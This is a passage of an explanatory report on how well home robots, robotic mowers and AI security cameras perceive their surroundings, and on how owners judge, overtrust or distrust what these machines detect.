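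Blade design seemed to matter more than distance sensing. Mowers with fixed blades injured the hedgehog in 27 of 50 tests, compared with 18 of 130 for mowers whose blades fold away when they hit something hard. Mowers with ultrasonic sensors also caused fewer injuries, but they all had folding blades, which may explain the difference.

Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues tested 19 robotic mower models in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (2023). Seven had ultrasonic sensors or radar, and none had a camera. One mower turned away from the hedgehog without touching it, but drove onto it when the researchers repeated the test. They suspect that the mower had first avoided something larger in the background, such as their camera. No technical feature had a clear effect on injuries in these tests, although only two models had fixed blades. Models the team had not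 tested before were generally less harmful than the older ones.

The tests cannot show how well a heat sensor would work, because a dead hedgehog gives off no body heat. A live hedgehog could also run away, but many stay put. In the companion study *Facing Danger*, researchers confronted live hedgehogs with a disarmed mower, and the most common posture, at 43 per cent, was standing with the snout tucked in.

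Rasmussen and colleagues propose a standard test that uses hedgehog dummies in two sizes, with 60 trials for each size. A mower would earn a "safe" label only if it turned away every time after at most nudging or tipping the dummy. A mower that injures one hedgehog in 50 would have about a 9 per cent chance of getting through all 120 trials without an injury, compared with 78 per cent in a 12-trial test like the one in 2021. The label would not require a mower to detect anything at a distance. That is reasonable, because a gentle bump followed by a quick retreat protects the hedgehog well enough.

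### Adding a sensor or clearing the floor

An extra sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the existing ones. Adding a camera to a laser does little to help a robot detect mirrors, because both sensors depend on light. An ultrasonic sensor can detect glass and mirrors by their echoes, because both reflect sound well. But its beam is wide, so it locates a chair leg only roughly, and soft materials absorb part of the sound.

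| Problem | Sensors that can help | What a household can do |
|---|---|---|
| Glass door | Ultrasonic sensor, polarisation camera | Stick opaque tape on the glass at sensor height |
| Floor-length mirror | Ultrasonic sensor | Use tape, or mark a no-go line in the app |
| Black rug | Downward sensor that measures distance instead of brightness | Roll up the rug, or vacuum it by hand |
| Plain wall | Laser, or a projector that adds a pattern | Usually nothing |
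| Cable | Sharper camera, or a closer look | Clip it to the wall or furniture |
| Sock or toy | Camera and depth sensor aimed at the floor | Pick it up |
| Pet waste | Camera, but with no guarantee | Check the floor before each run |
| Hedgehog | None shown to work reliably in the 2021 and 2023 tests | Mow by day and check the lawn first |

More sensors also mean more conflicting readings. If the laser detects nothing within five metres but the ultrasonic sensor detects an obstacle at one metre, the software has to choose between them. The shorter distance is the safer choice for a robot that is about to move, although the robot will then stop for some obstacles that don't exist. Software can also try to correct a depth sensor's readings without new hardware. *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026) takes this approach to glass, using a learned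 model's estimate of depth.

For movable objects, tidying is cheaper and more reliable than better sensing because it takes them out of the robot's path. A glass door needs taping only once, but cables, toys and socks have to be picked up every day. That work falls to the owner, who bought the robot to reduce housework, and someone who can't easily bend down or see a cable may not be able to do it at all.

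## How well do cameras and robots perform in real homes?

Performance in real homes is harder to score than performance in a controlled test. A reviewer can lay out the same six obstacles for every robot vacuum and count the collisions, but in a real home nobody arranges the objects and usually nobody checks what the machine did. Some evidence now exists for two kinds of product, security cameras that describe events in words and humanoid robots that attempt whole chores. The evidence on cameras is mostly anecdotes from reviewers and owners, while the best figures on robots come from a manufacturer.

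### Cameras that write descriptions

Google launched Gemini for Home, an AI assistant for its cameras, doorbells and speakers, in early access in October 2025, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*. In an example from Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, the new system might report a dog barking and digging in the garden, while an older camera would report only that it had detected an animal. Owners can search old footage by typing a question, and every evening they receive a written summary of the day called a Home Brief.

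When Ryan Whitwam tested the system for Ars Technica in late 2025, it reported a dog in the family room as a deer. Around the same time, a reviewer for 9to5Google called the new labels invaluable, because older alerts showed little more than that something had moved. In that trial, the system recognised a chicken but labelled a disc-golf cart a bicycle and a leaf blower a rake. Such mistakes do little harm to someone who only wants to find a particular clip.

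Some owners had worse errors. Android Authority describes a Home Brief that reported activity in a house where, according to the owner, nobody had been for 24 hours. Another owner's system mistook a dog across the street for a person on the porch, and a passing car's headlights for a person moving indoors. A false report of a stranger is more serious than one of a deer in the family room because the owner is more likely to call the police.

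In Android Authority's *Gemini’s camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons*, an Australian owner complains that the system kept describing cats as raccoons, which don't live wild in Australia, even though the owner had entered the correct location. It also sometimes described kangaroos and wallabies as people, although it recognised kangaroos at other times. The site suspects that the training data were not international enough, which would make this a case of distribution shift. A person in Sydney who glimpsed a small animal by the bins would not expect it to be a raccoon, even if it looked like one.

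Complaints like these show what kinds of error occur, but not how often. People rarely post about descriptions that were right. They also can't complain about an event the camera missed unless they learn of it some other way, so misses are probably under-reported compared with false alarms.

### Has Gemini for Home improved?

Tom's Guide's *Google vs. Ring vs. Arlo* compared cameras from six brands and ranked Google first for descriptions and other generative features, calling the results "pretty accurate". The reviewer considered package detection more or less solved, but Google's camera regularly labelled the reviewer an unfamiliar face until they had corrected its records a few times. The comparison gives no error counts.

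Google has continued to change the system. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* that since June it has also used clothing and other signals to identify people whose faces are hidden. This should help it name more people, but it might mistake a guest in a borrowed raincoat for the family member who owns it. Sharma (2026) reports in *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts* that in November Google's newest wired cameras got more precise boundaries for activity zones, the parts of the picture that owners select for alerts. The change is meant to reduce alerts about cars and animals just outside a zone. T3's *Google Home’s new updates include smoother Gemini responses, Nest Cam improvements* describes a separate set of fixes and labels Gemini for Home "Early Access".

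The descriptions can now include sounds such as breaking glass or screaming, but only if movement, a person, an animal, a package or a vehicle has already triggered a recording. If a window breaks out of the camera's view and nothing in view moves, no description will mention it. Google sells separate alerts for the sound of breaking glass.

Google's support page gives no accuracy figures, so owners can't tell from it whether the system mistakes dogs for deer less often than it did a year ago. They can check a sample by comparing descriptions with the clips. If 100 descriptions in a row are right, the true error rate is probably below 3 per cent. Even at 3 per cent, a daily summary of 20 events would contain at least one mistake on about 46 per cent of days (1 − 0.97²⁰).

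These errors matter more when other devices respond to them. Engadget reports that owners can now create automations that start when a camera detects something they have described. If the system mistakes headlights for a person, it might turn on every light in the house in the middle of the night.

### One intrusion in 10,000 events

A camera can be right almost every time and still produce alerts that are nearly always wrong. Suppose it records 10,000 events, and only one is a real intrusion. Suppose also that it raises an alarm for 95 per cent of intrusions and for 1 per cent of harmless events. The expected numbers are

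real alerts = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

false alerts = 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99

share of alerts that are real = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 99.99) = 0.94 per cent.

The camera judges 99 per cent of events correctly, but about one alert in a hundred is real. At 30 events a day, 10,000 events would take about eleven months, and the owner would get roughly two false alarms a week.

Better detection barely changes this result, because there is only one intrusion to detect. Reducing false alarms helps much more:

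| Change to the system | Expected alerts per 10,000 original events | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 0.9% |
| It detects every intrusion | 101 | 1.0% |
| It raises half as many false alarms | 51 | 1.9% |
| Activity zones remove four fifths of the harmless events | 21 | 4.5% |
| A second, independent detector must also respond | 1.9 | 47% |

The last two changes also make the system more likely to miss a real intruder. It ignores anyone who stays outside the activity zone, and if two detectors must agree, the chance of an alarm during a real intrusion falls from 95 to about 90 per cent. For the agreement rule to help, the second detector must also fail for different reasons from the first, as a contact switch on the front door would.

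The same accuracy works well for common events. If 1,000 of the 10,000 events are parcel deliveries, the camera reports 950 of them and raises 90 false alarms, so 91 per cent of the alerts are real. A reviewer who tests cameras on parcels and visitors for a few weeks can therefore call them accurate, even though a single intruder alert is almost useless until the owner looks at the clip.

### A robot in 30 unfamiliar homes

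Robots have to act on what they detect, and a chore can fail in many places. On 17 September 2026, Figure published a test of Helix 2.5, the model that controls its humanoid robot. The robot attempted three chores in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where the company had never collected data. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules:

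| Chore | Required result | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Fold towels | Four corners within about an inch of each other | 3 minutes per towel |
| Make the bed | Pillows and both upper duvet corners in the top third of the bed, with the duvet smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

Figure set these rules in advance and gave no credit for partly finished chores. An attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The toys, towels and bedding were not in Figure's training data for the three chores, and the company did not adjust the model between homes.

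The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 per cent, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site. A second model had the same design and learned the chores from the same data, but without first training on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of human behaviour. It succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts, though Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* gives 8.3 per cent. Evaluators scored the attempts blind.

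Index contains video that people record with a phone app or wearable cameras. Леви reports more than 86,000 active participants a week and about 35 minutes of new video every second, which would mean some 2,100 people are recording at any moment. None of the test chores made up more than 1.9 per cent of the collection, so the comparison is good evidence that video of people doing many different things helps a robot do a particular chore in a new place.

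It is weaker evidence of how far home robots have advanced, because the 9 per cent comes from a model that started with no prior training. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a vision-language model and learned from data collected where it would later work. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate at a single site while using half as much data to learn the chores. The advance over Helix 02 is therefore that Figure no longer has to collect data in each home, which matters a great deal to a company that wants to sell robots to the public.

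Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that these are company figures without independent peer review. Allowing only for chance, the true success rate on such attempts would be between about 52 and 61 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger, because attempts in the same home share the same furniture and light, and the three chores leave out most housework. None involves hot pans, stairs or breakable glasses. Figure says it has not solved general humanoid robotics, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

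The same article describes an earlier Figure robot that moved more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in about 1,250 hours. BMW had added safety barriers and partitions, and the robot repeated one narrow job. Such barriers are impractical in a living room, where people drop toys and other things on the floor.

### What 56 per cent means for each step

A chore consists of many steps, and one bad step can ruin it. If a chore has n steps, each succeeds with the same probability p, and the steps don't affect one another, then

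chance of finishing = pⁿ.

A robot with a 56 per cent chance of finishing a 20-step chore would still get each step right about 97 per cent of the time, if the steps are independent and equally likely to succeed (0.56 to the power of 1/20 is about 0.971).

| Chores finished | Success needed per step, with 20 steps | Failures per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 88.7% | 113 |
| 56% | 97.1% | 29 |
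| 90% | 99.5% | 5 |
| 99% | 99.95% | 0.5 |

On this simple model, training on Index cut the failure rate per step to about a quarter of its earlier level. For the robot to finish 90 per cent of chores, the rate would have to fall again, to less than a fifth of its new level. If the robot has a 56 per cent chance of finishing each chore, an owner who asked for three chores a day would get all three done on about one day in six.

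In practice, some steps are harder than others. Most failures in making a bed might happen at the same step, such as finding the corner of a duvet that hangs between the mattress and the wall. Robots can also try again, and Gulf News reports that Helix 2.5 recovered from some mistakes without help. If a robot always detected a failed step and had time for one more attempt, a success rate of 83 per cent per attempt would give the same 97 per cent per step. But a robot won't retry a step if it doesn't detect the failure, so it will leave a toy on the carpet if it wrongly detects that the toy is already in the basket.

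Very different failures also count the same under this pass mark. A robot fails if it puts only 13 of 14 toys in the basket, and it also fails if a person has to stop it from hurting somebody. Most owners would be pleased with the first robot. The number of safety interventions would be far more useful than the 56 per cent for deciding whether to leave a robot alone with a toddler.

### NEO and its remote operators

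Helix 2.5 is not on sale to households, but 1X is taking orders for NEO. According to Market Business News, NEO costs $20,000 for early access or $499 a month, with a refundable $200 deposit. When 1X launched the robot in October 2025, it said NEO could do tasks such as opening doors, fetching things and switching off lights by itself. Owners can schedule a session with a remote operator for harder chores.

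Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO around the time of its launch, and a remote operator controlled everything it did for her. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. The test showed a good deal about NEO's body and cameras, but not whether its software can recognise a dishwasher. A buyer who watches a video of a robot at work should first find out whether a person was controlling it.

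In late September 2026, NEO's order page still listed 2026 as the start of US deliveries. Subscribers would get their robots later, and deliveries to other countries would begin in 2027. Market Business News treats these dates as company plans, not as evidence of widespread use in homes. The dates don't show whether any customer had received a robot by late September, and there is no success rate for NEO comparable to Figure's.

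A remote operator makes up for some of the robot's perceptual limits, but not all. Someone looking through NEO's cameras can recognise an unusual kettle that the software has never encountered. But they can't see anything outside the cameras' field of view, may overlook a clean glass door or a thin cable, and can be inattentive. The operator also sees inside the home, which some owners will mind.

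### Which part of the robot failed?

A robot might leave a toy on the living-room floor for several reasons. It may not have seen the toy, either because the sofa hid it from the camera or because the software labelled it as part of the rug. It may have detected the toy from the doorway but lost track of it after turning round. It may have picked the toy up and let it slip, or planned badly and run out of time because it carried each toy to the basket by a long route. A whole-task score counts all of these as the same failure, but they need different repairs, and a better camera would help with only some of them.

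Researchers can separate the causes of failure by replacing one part of the system at a time. They might give the robot the exact position of every toy and run the test again. If its success rate rose from 56 to 75 per cent, not knowing where the toys were would account for at least 19 points of the shortfall. If it stayed at 56, better vision alone would probably not help.

Teleoperation is another such test. A person controls the robot in place of its software, using the robot's own cameras and hands. If the operator can pick up the toy, the cameras and fingers are good enough for that job, and the fault lies in the software's recognition, memory, planning or control. If the operator fails too, more software training is unlikely to solve the problem.

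Figure changed only the training in its comparison, so the results show that Index made the robot better at finishing chores. But the improvement could have come from recognising unfamiliar towels, handling them more skilfully, or both.

### Moving the camera, the lamp or the bowl

Simulated tests can isolate the effect of a change, which is hard to do in a real home. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Leading vision-language-action models complete well over 90 per cent of them, but the standard test uses scenes very similar to those in training.

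*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed one condition at a time and tested several models. One of the strongest was OpenVLA-OFT, a refined version of the open model OpenVLA. Its approximate results were:

| What changed | Tasks finished |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% |
| Background textures | 93% |
| Lighting | 89% |
| Noise in the image | 76% |
| Arrangement of objects | 74% |
| Camera position | 56% |
| Starting position of the arm | 32% |

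Changing the lighting hurt the robot's performance much less than changing the camera's viewpoint. This makes sense if the model has learned to connect places in the picture with movements of the arm. Brighter light doesn't change where a bowl appears in the picture, but moving the camera does, so the old movement misses the bowl even though it is in the same place on the table.

The researchers then trained the model on more varied scenes. Its success with a moved camera rose above 90 per cent, so that weakness came largely from a gap in the training data. Success with a different starting position for the arm stayed at around 30 per cent. The bowl is just as visible in that case, so the robot probably struggles mostly with finding a new path to it. A household that blamed the robot's vision for such a failure would probably be wrong.

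In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), models that scored above 90 per cent on the standard tasks scored zero under some changes to objects, positions and instructions. Some still made the grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object. These models had memorised a movement and made little use of the camera images. The standard score could not reveal this, because the memorised movement ends at the right object in the standard scenes.

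Both studies used simulators and models from 2025, so their percentages do not predict how a current robot will perform in a kitchen. Helix 2.5 finished more than half its chores even though the rooms, furniture and objects were all new, which a robot repeating memorised movements could hardly have done. But because these all changed together, its score doesn't show which change caused the failures. A fair test in a home would repeat the same chore with one change at a time, such as a moved basket, closed curtains or different towels.

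### Smaller models for cheaper machines

A model that runs in a data centre may be too large for the computer inside a robot. Manufacturers can shrink it through quantisation, which means storing its parameters less precisely. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but only 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The lower precision rounds some different values to the same number, which can slightly change the model's answers.

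The *OpenVLA* paper (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) tested its model on a real robot arm at different levels of numerical precision. The model succeeded in about 71 per cent of trials at 16 bits and 72 per cent at 4 bits, where it used less than half the memory. At 8 bits, it succeeded in only 58 per cent. The team attributes the drop to the 8-bit version running more slowly on their hardware, so that it sent the arm fewer commands per second. A robot can therefore get worse at a chore because it reacts too late, even if its vision is unchanged.

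A compressed model can perform as well as the original in good conditions but worse in difficult ones. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found that compressing networks that classify photographs could leave overall accuracy almost unchanged while concentrating the new errors on a small set of unusual or difficult images. Heavily compressed networks were also more sensitive to blur, noise and other image damage. The networks studied were much simpler than the models in today's robots, so the size of the effect may be different. But unusual objects, poor light and smeared lenses are common in homes, and a manufacturer that tested its compressed model only on clean, bright pictures could easily miss the drop in performance.

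## What do owners believe a robot can see?

A manufacturer can measure how often its robot misses a cable in poor light, but an owner usually has to guess. If someone at the kitchen table asks a humanoid robot to fetch "the glass", meaning the one on the worktop, and the robot hasn't detected it, the robot may bring a different glass or stand still for no obvious reason. *The Perceptual Belief Problem* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2021) describes the general difficulty. To predict what a robot will do, people have to judge what it has registered about the things around it, and most people don't know how its sensors work.

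It is easy to judge what another person can see, because people have much the same eyes. Someone can see a glass on the worktop if they are facing it, but not if their back is turned. Applying the same rule to robots leads people to underestimate what they can detect in some cases and overestimate it in others. A vacuum with a spinning laser detects a chair behind it but may miss a cable directly in front.

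*Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020), an earlier set of experiments, tested whether people do judge a robot's perception by their own. Volunteers watched videos of Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, facing two containers, one of which held a ball. Someone drew a curtain in front of Pepper, moved the ball to the other container and asked Pepper where it was. An eye tracker recorded which of Pepper's arms the volunteers looked at before it pointed, showing where they expected it to point.

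When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 viewers who gave a usable glance expected Pepper to point to the old location, as a person would. When it was a transparent shower curtain, four expected the old location and six the new one. These viewers evidently weren't sure that a robot can see through clear plastic. Their doubt is reasonable, given what glass does to depth sensors. In a third version, the containers made a noise when the ball moved. The paper concludes that all eight viewers with a usable glance assumed Pepper had heard it, but it contradicts itself about which arm they looked at. The groups are very small because only about 38 per cent of viewings produced a usable glance.

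### A strip one and a half metres wide

People can detect things across more than 180 degrees, although they see only the middle sharply. Pepper's camera covers 54.4 degrees from side to side. The width of the strip it covers is

width = 2 × distance × tan(field of view ÷ 2),

so at 1.5 metres it is 2 × 1.5 × tan 27.2° = 1.54 metres. If Pepper faces the middle of a three-metre worktop from that distance, its picture contains only about half of the worktop. At half a metre, the strip is 51 centimetres wide, which is less than a standard dishwasher.

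The vertical angle is narrower still, at 44.6 degrees. If a camera with that angle points straight ahead from 1.1 metres above the floor, its picture includes no floor closer than about 2.7 metres, so it misses a cable lying right in front of the robot. Robots can turn their heads, and some, such as NEO, have wide-angle cameras. But an owner who sees a robot facing a table may not know which part of the table the camera has covered.

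In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026) tested whether people allow for this. They recruited 41 people aged 18 to 30 at their university and had them build a toy aeroplane from parts on a table in front of Pepper. For each part or tool they needed, participants judged whether Pepper could see it, and were not told whether they were right. If they thought Pepper could see it, they asked Pepper to hand it over. Otherwise, they said they would fetch it themselves.

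The participants wore augmented-reality headsets, which add computer-drawn objects to the wearer's view of the room. In one round the headset added nothing, and in each of the others it showed one of four indicators of Pepper's field of view. The first made Pepper's eye sockets deeper, so that their edges appeared to limit its view to 54.4 degrees. The second put blocks beside its eyes. The third extended panels from its eyes to the table, and the fourth put blocks on the table at the edges of its view. Everyone tried the first two indicators and the round without one, and then either the third or the fourth.

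| Indicator | Correct judgements | Average confidence (out of 7) | Confidence of those who were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 of 41 (66%) | 5.73 | 5.57 |
| Deeper eye sockets | 35 of 41 (85%) | 5.61 | 5.50 |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 29 of 41 (71%) | 5.32 | 5.25 |
| Panels from eyes to table | 17 of 21 (81%) | 6.19 | 6.50 |
| Blocks on the table | 19 of 20 (95%) | 5.85 | Not reported (one person) |

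The counts are calculated from the published percentages. Random guessing would be right half the time, and the team found no conclusive evidence that people without an indicator did better. Those who were wrong were nearly as confident as the whole group, so an owner who feels sure that the robot has seen the glass may have little basis for that confidence.

Deeper eye sockets led to eight more correct judgements than no indicator, and a manufacturer could build them into the robot's head. Wang and colleagues suggest that the sockets work because people can compare the robot's eyes with their own. The blocks beside the eyes led to only two more correct judgements, which could easily be chance. Blocks on the table did best, but only 20 people tried them, always in their last round, after some practice. The team compared each indicator with chance, not with the others, so the exact order of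 the four is uncertain.

The headset could draw only half-transparent panels, and several participants mistook them for beams showing what Pepper could see, when the panels marked what it couldn't. One thought a "flare" was lighting up the red screwdriver. This misreading probably explains why the four people who answered wrongly with the panels were so confident.

All the participants were young, and about half said they had experience with robots. The task also prompted them to think about what Pepper could see. In a kitchen, nobody prompts owners to do this before they make a request, so they may well do worse than 66 per cent.

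### From one success to the next task

Owners also infer what else a robot can do from what they have watched it do. This works well with people because their skills tend to go together, so a guest who can fillet a fish can presumably slice an onion. A machine that does well at a hard task may still fail at one that people find easier, like the model that excelled at college-level questions but failed half of a set of children's puzzles.

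Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise in this way about language models. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how it had answered another and could revise the estimate. The team collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they mostly reasoned as they would about a person. For example, a wrong answer in chemistry lowered their expectations for a question about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom didn't affect their expectations for arithmetic. Wrong answers also had more effect than right ones. A model trained on these judgements predicted a change of mind after 46 per cent of wrong answers and 32 per cent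 of right ones.

One success is a poor guide to how a machine will do on similar tasks when its abilities are uneven. In one example, Llama-2 70B, an open language model, correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after several swaps. Participants then expected it to correctly answer a nearly identical question about a teammate, but it got the answer wrong.

A robot vacuum that avoids more kinds of obstacles can do worse in practice if its owner overestimates what it avoids. Suppose one vacuum avoids only shoes, while another avoids shoes and cables. The first owner sees the vacuum damage a cable and clears the floor before every run from then on. The second owner sees the vacuum steer around both shoes and cables, concludes that it avoids everything, and leaves the floor as it is. If there are dog feces on the floor, the second vacuum runs over them and makes a worse mess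 than the first.

Vafa and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal is possible for almost any pair of models in which one is better than the other. Their evidence that it happens with real models is weaker. They scored eight models on how well the models' answers matched people's expectations. With right and wrong answers weighted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. With wrong answers weighted 99 times as heavily, as they might be for medical advice, it scored lowest, at 0.379. The other seven scored between 0.381 and 0.392 under that weighting, and the calculation used only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so a new sample could easily change the order.

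There is less evidence about vision models. *Do Explanations Make VQA Models More Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people could predict the answers and failures of a model that answered questions about pictures. People predicted better when they saw the model's actual answers as they went along, but not when they were given explanations of how it reached its answers, such as maps of the areas it relied on. That model is far weaker than current ones, but the result suggests that an owner would learn more from watching a robot than from reading about how it works.

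### Following a robot that has just gone wrong

Overtrust means relying on a system more than its reliability justifies. For example, an owner may let a robot reach across the worktop because they wrongly assume it has detected a glass. The best-known experiment on overtrust tested a more general question, whether people would still follow a robot after seeing it fail.

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide volunteers to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm went off. The robot pointed to an exit the volunteers had not used before, and all 26 followed its directions instead of leaving the way they had come in. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't go back the way they had come.

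Thirteen of the 26 had seen the robot guide badly, and all 13 still followed it. If only 79 per cent of people would follow such a robot, a group of 13 would all do so about one time in 20, so the true rate is probably high but may not be close to 100 per cent. The volunteers may also have thought that the robot had information about the fire that they lacked, or that researchers wouldn't let it lead them into danger, a reassurance that an owner alone at home doesn't have.

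Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, ran a similar test with 40 people in a house. A companion robot behaved normally with one group and made obvious mistakes with the other. It then made odd requests, such as asking its guest to throw away unopened letters or pour orange juice into a plant pot. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they complied with its requests about as often as the other group. Compliance depended more on the request, including whether the person could undo the result. So owners' survey answers that they don't trust their robot may not predict whether they will double-check what it does.

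Other studies found more caution. Robinette and some of the same colleagues had earlier run online simulations of an evacuation, in which people were much less likely to follow a robot that had just guided them badly. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a robot outside a locked student residence and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Only 19 per cent of people on their own let it in, compared with 71 per cent of groups. When the robot appeared to be delivering food, 76 per cent of people on their own let it in. They knew no more about its abilities than the others did, so its apparent job was enough to make them trust it.

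### Giving up after one mistake

People can also rely on a machine too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They seemed to forgive a human forecaster more readily for the same kinds of mistake.

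The situations were quite different, which may be why this looks like the opposite of the evacuation result. People in the smoke had to decide at once and may not have felt confident about any alternative, while people in the forecasting experiments had time and an obvious substitute. Housework is more like forecasting, because an owner whose robot drops a plate can go back to emptying the dishwasher by hand, and may do so even if the robot breaks fewer plates than the family does. Keeping watch at night is different, because without a camera, usually nobody would be watching.

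With cameras, the more likely problem is that owners stop responding to alerts. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied people who had to respond to alarms of varying reliability while doing another task. About nine in ten roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, so if half were real, they would answer about half. In the security camera example, with one real intrusion in 10,000 events, only about one alert in a hundred was real. An owner who behaved the same way would open about one clip in a hundred and would probably miss the intrusion. This is only a rough estimate, because the alarms in the experiment were much more reliable than the camera's alerts. Looking at a clip also takes little effort, which should make owners more likely to check.

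The same owner can make both mistakes, because some of a robot's failures are easier to notice than others. When a vacuum jams on a tassel, the owner has to free it and so learns about the problem at once. If a camera fails to report a visitor, nothing alerts the owner, who may go on trusting the camera for years.

### Does a human-like body raise expectations?

People may expect a robot with a face to see as humans do. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed 180 people in Britain a picture of one of three robots supposed to help with housework. On a scale of human-likeness from 0 to 100, Toyota's one-armed Human Support Robot scores about 10, the small humanoid Nao 46, and Nadine, which looks like a woman, 97. Participants read about ten chores the robot had done, such as separating light and dark washing, and wrote how they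 would expect it to explain each one.

In most of the 1,800 explanations, people attributed some mental capacity to the robot, even for the plainest of the three robots. They did so more often the more human the robot looked. They mostly attributed perception, desires and thinking, and rarely feelings. One expected explanation for Nadine was that "it saw creases in the fabric", while one for the Toyota robot was that its sensors had responded to the dark.

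Kopecka and Such counted even explanations such as "The fridge was empty" as signs of human-like perception, although people might say the same about a fridge with a sensor in it. The high share for the plain robot may therefore reflect how people talk about any machine that does something useful. Kopecka and Such also didn't ask how widely or sharply people thought the robots could see, so their results can't show that a plainer body would correct those beliefs.

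A robot's face can also mislead people about where its cameras are. Figure's latest robot has a camera in each palm, so someone who turns its head to the wall for privacy may leave a palm camera pointing into the room.

### Which remedies have evidence?

Showing people the limits of a robot's view has the most direct support, from Wang's experiment, but few people will wear a headset for household chores. Wang and colleagues suggest that a projector above the table could draw the edges of the view, or that the robot could hold its arms out along them, but they have not tested either. A household could mark what the robot sees from its usual position with two strips of tape on the worktop, though the marks would be wrong as soon as the robot moved or turned its head.

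Watching a robot succeed and fail also seems to help people judge what it can see. In another of their Pepper experiments, Thellman and Ziemke showed viewers five rounds in which the robot defied expectations, either by pointing to the right container despite the opaque curtain or by failing to do so through the transparent one. Viewers predicted correctly in 26 per cent of the usable cases in the first round, 64 per cent in the second, and between 69 and 75 per cent after that. Most of the improvement therefore came from watching a single round. A household robot's blind spots are less clear-cut than those in the experiment, so learning them would probably take longer.

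There is weaker evidence that simply telling people about a robot's limits helps. In the final Pepper experiment, some viewers first read a sentence about what the robot could or couldn't perceive. They predicted correctly in 24 of 38 cases (63 per cent), compared with 16 of 36 (44 per cent) for those who read nothing. The difference was not statistically significant, and Thellman and Ziemke conclude that verbal information may be of limited value. But the experiment was too small to rule out a gain of 19 percentage points, which would be worthwhile. Viewers who read that the robot could see through an opaque curtain did clearly better than those who read nothing.

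Technical explanations seem to work best when people can also follow what the robot is detecting. *Why robots should be technical* (Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues, 2020) describes an online study of a robot that could recognise an object only by a printed marker attached to it, much like a QR code. The 122 participants watched three videos in which someone made a mistake while trying to teach the robot the name of an object, and had to explain what had gone wrong. In one video, the person held the marker sideways, so the robot's camera couldn't read it.

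Some people first watched a video about how the robot worked. Others saw a live display next to the action, showing the robot's camera picture with a box around each detected marker. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither. Across the three mistakes, neither the video nor the display clearly helped on its own, but people who had both explained more mistakes correctly than any other group. For the sideways marker, the video alone also seems to have helped.

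A display of what the robot is detecting may confuse people if it isn't explained, and an explanation alone doesn't show what the robot is detecting now. An app could provide both by marking detected obstacles on a map and explaining that a blank area may contain things the vacuum has missed. Without that explanation, an owner might take the blank area for clear floor.

A demonstration could serve some of the same purpose when a robot arrives. Whoever delivers it could put a cable, a sock and a glass in front of it and let the owner watch which ones it misses. Showing only failures might put people off, as the forecasting experiments suggest, while a polished demonstration would encourage them to expect too much. The most useful examples are probably pairs of objects that look equally easy to spot but aren't for the robot, such as a white cable and a black one on the same dark floor. The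 owner may have to repeat the test after a software update, because the new version may detect the black cable but miss something the old version found.

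## Can a vision system tell when it has not seen properly?

An owner can find some of a robot's blind spots by putting a cable and a sock in front of it, but nobody can test every object in every light. A system that flagged its own likely errors would help more. When the evidence was too weak, it could decline to answer or act, or ask a person, which is called abstention. To do this, the system needs a signal that drops when its view gets worse, and the obvious candidate is its confidence.

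### Confidence and accuracy

A system is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. To measure calibration, researchers group the system's answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about the example kitchen. It gives 60 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 45 of them right, which is 75 per cent. It gives the other 40 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60 per cent. The error is

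(60 × 0.15 + 40 × 0) ÷ 100 = 0.09.

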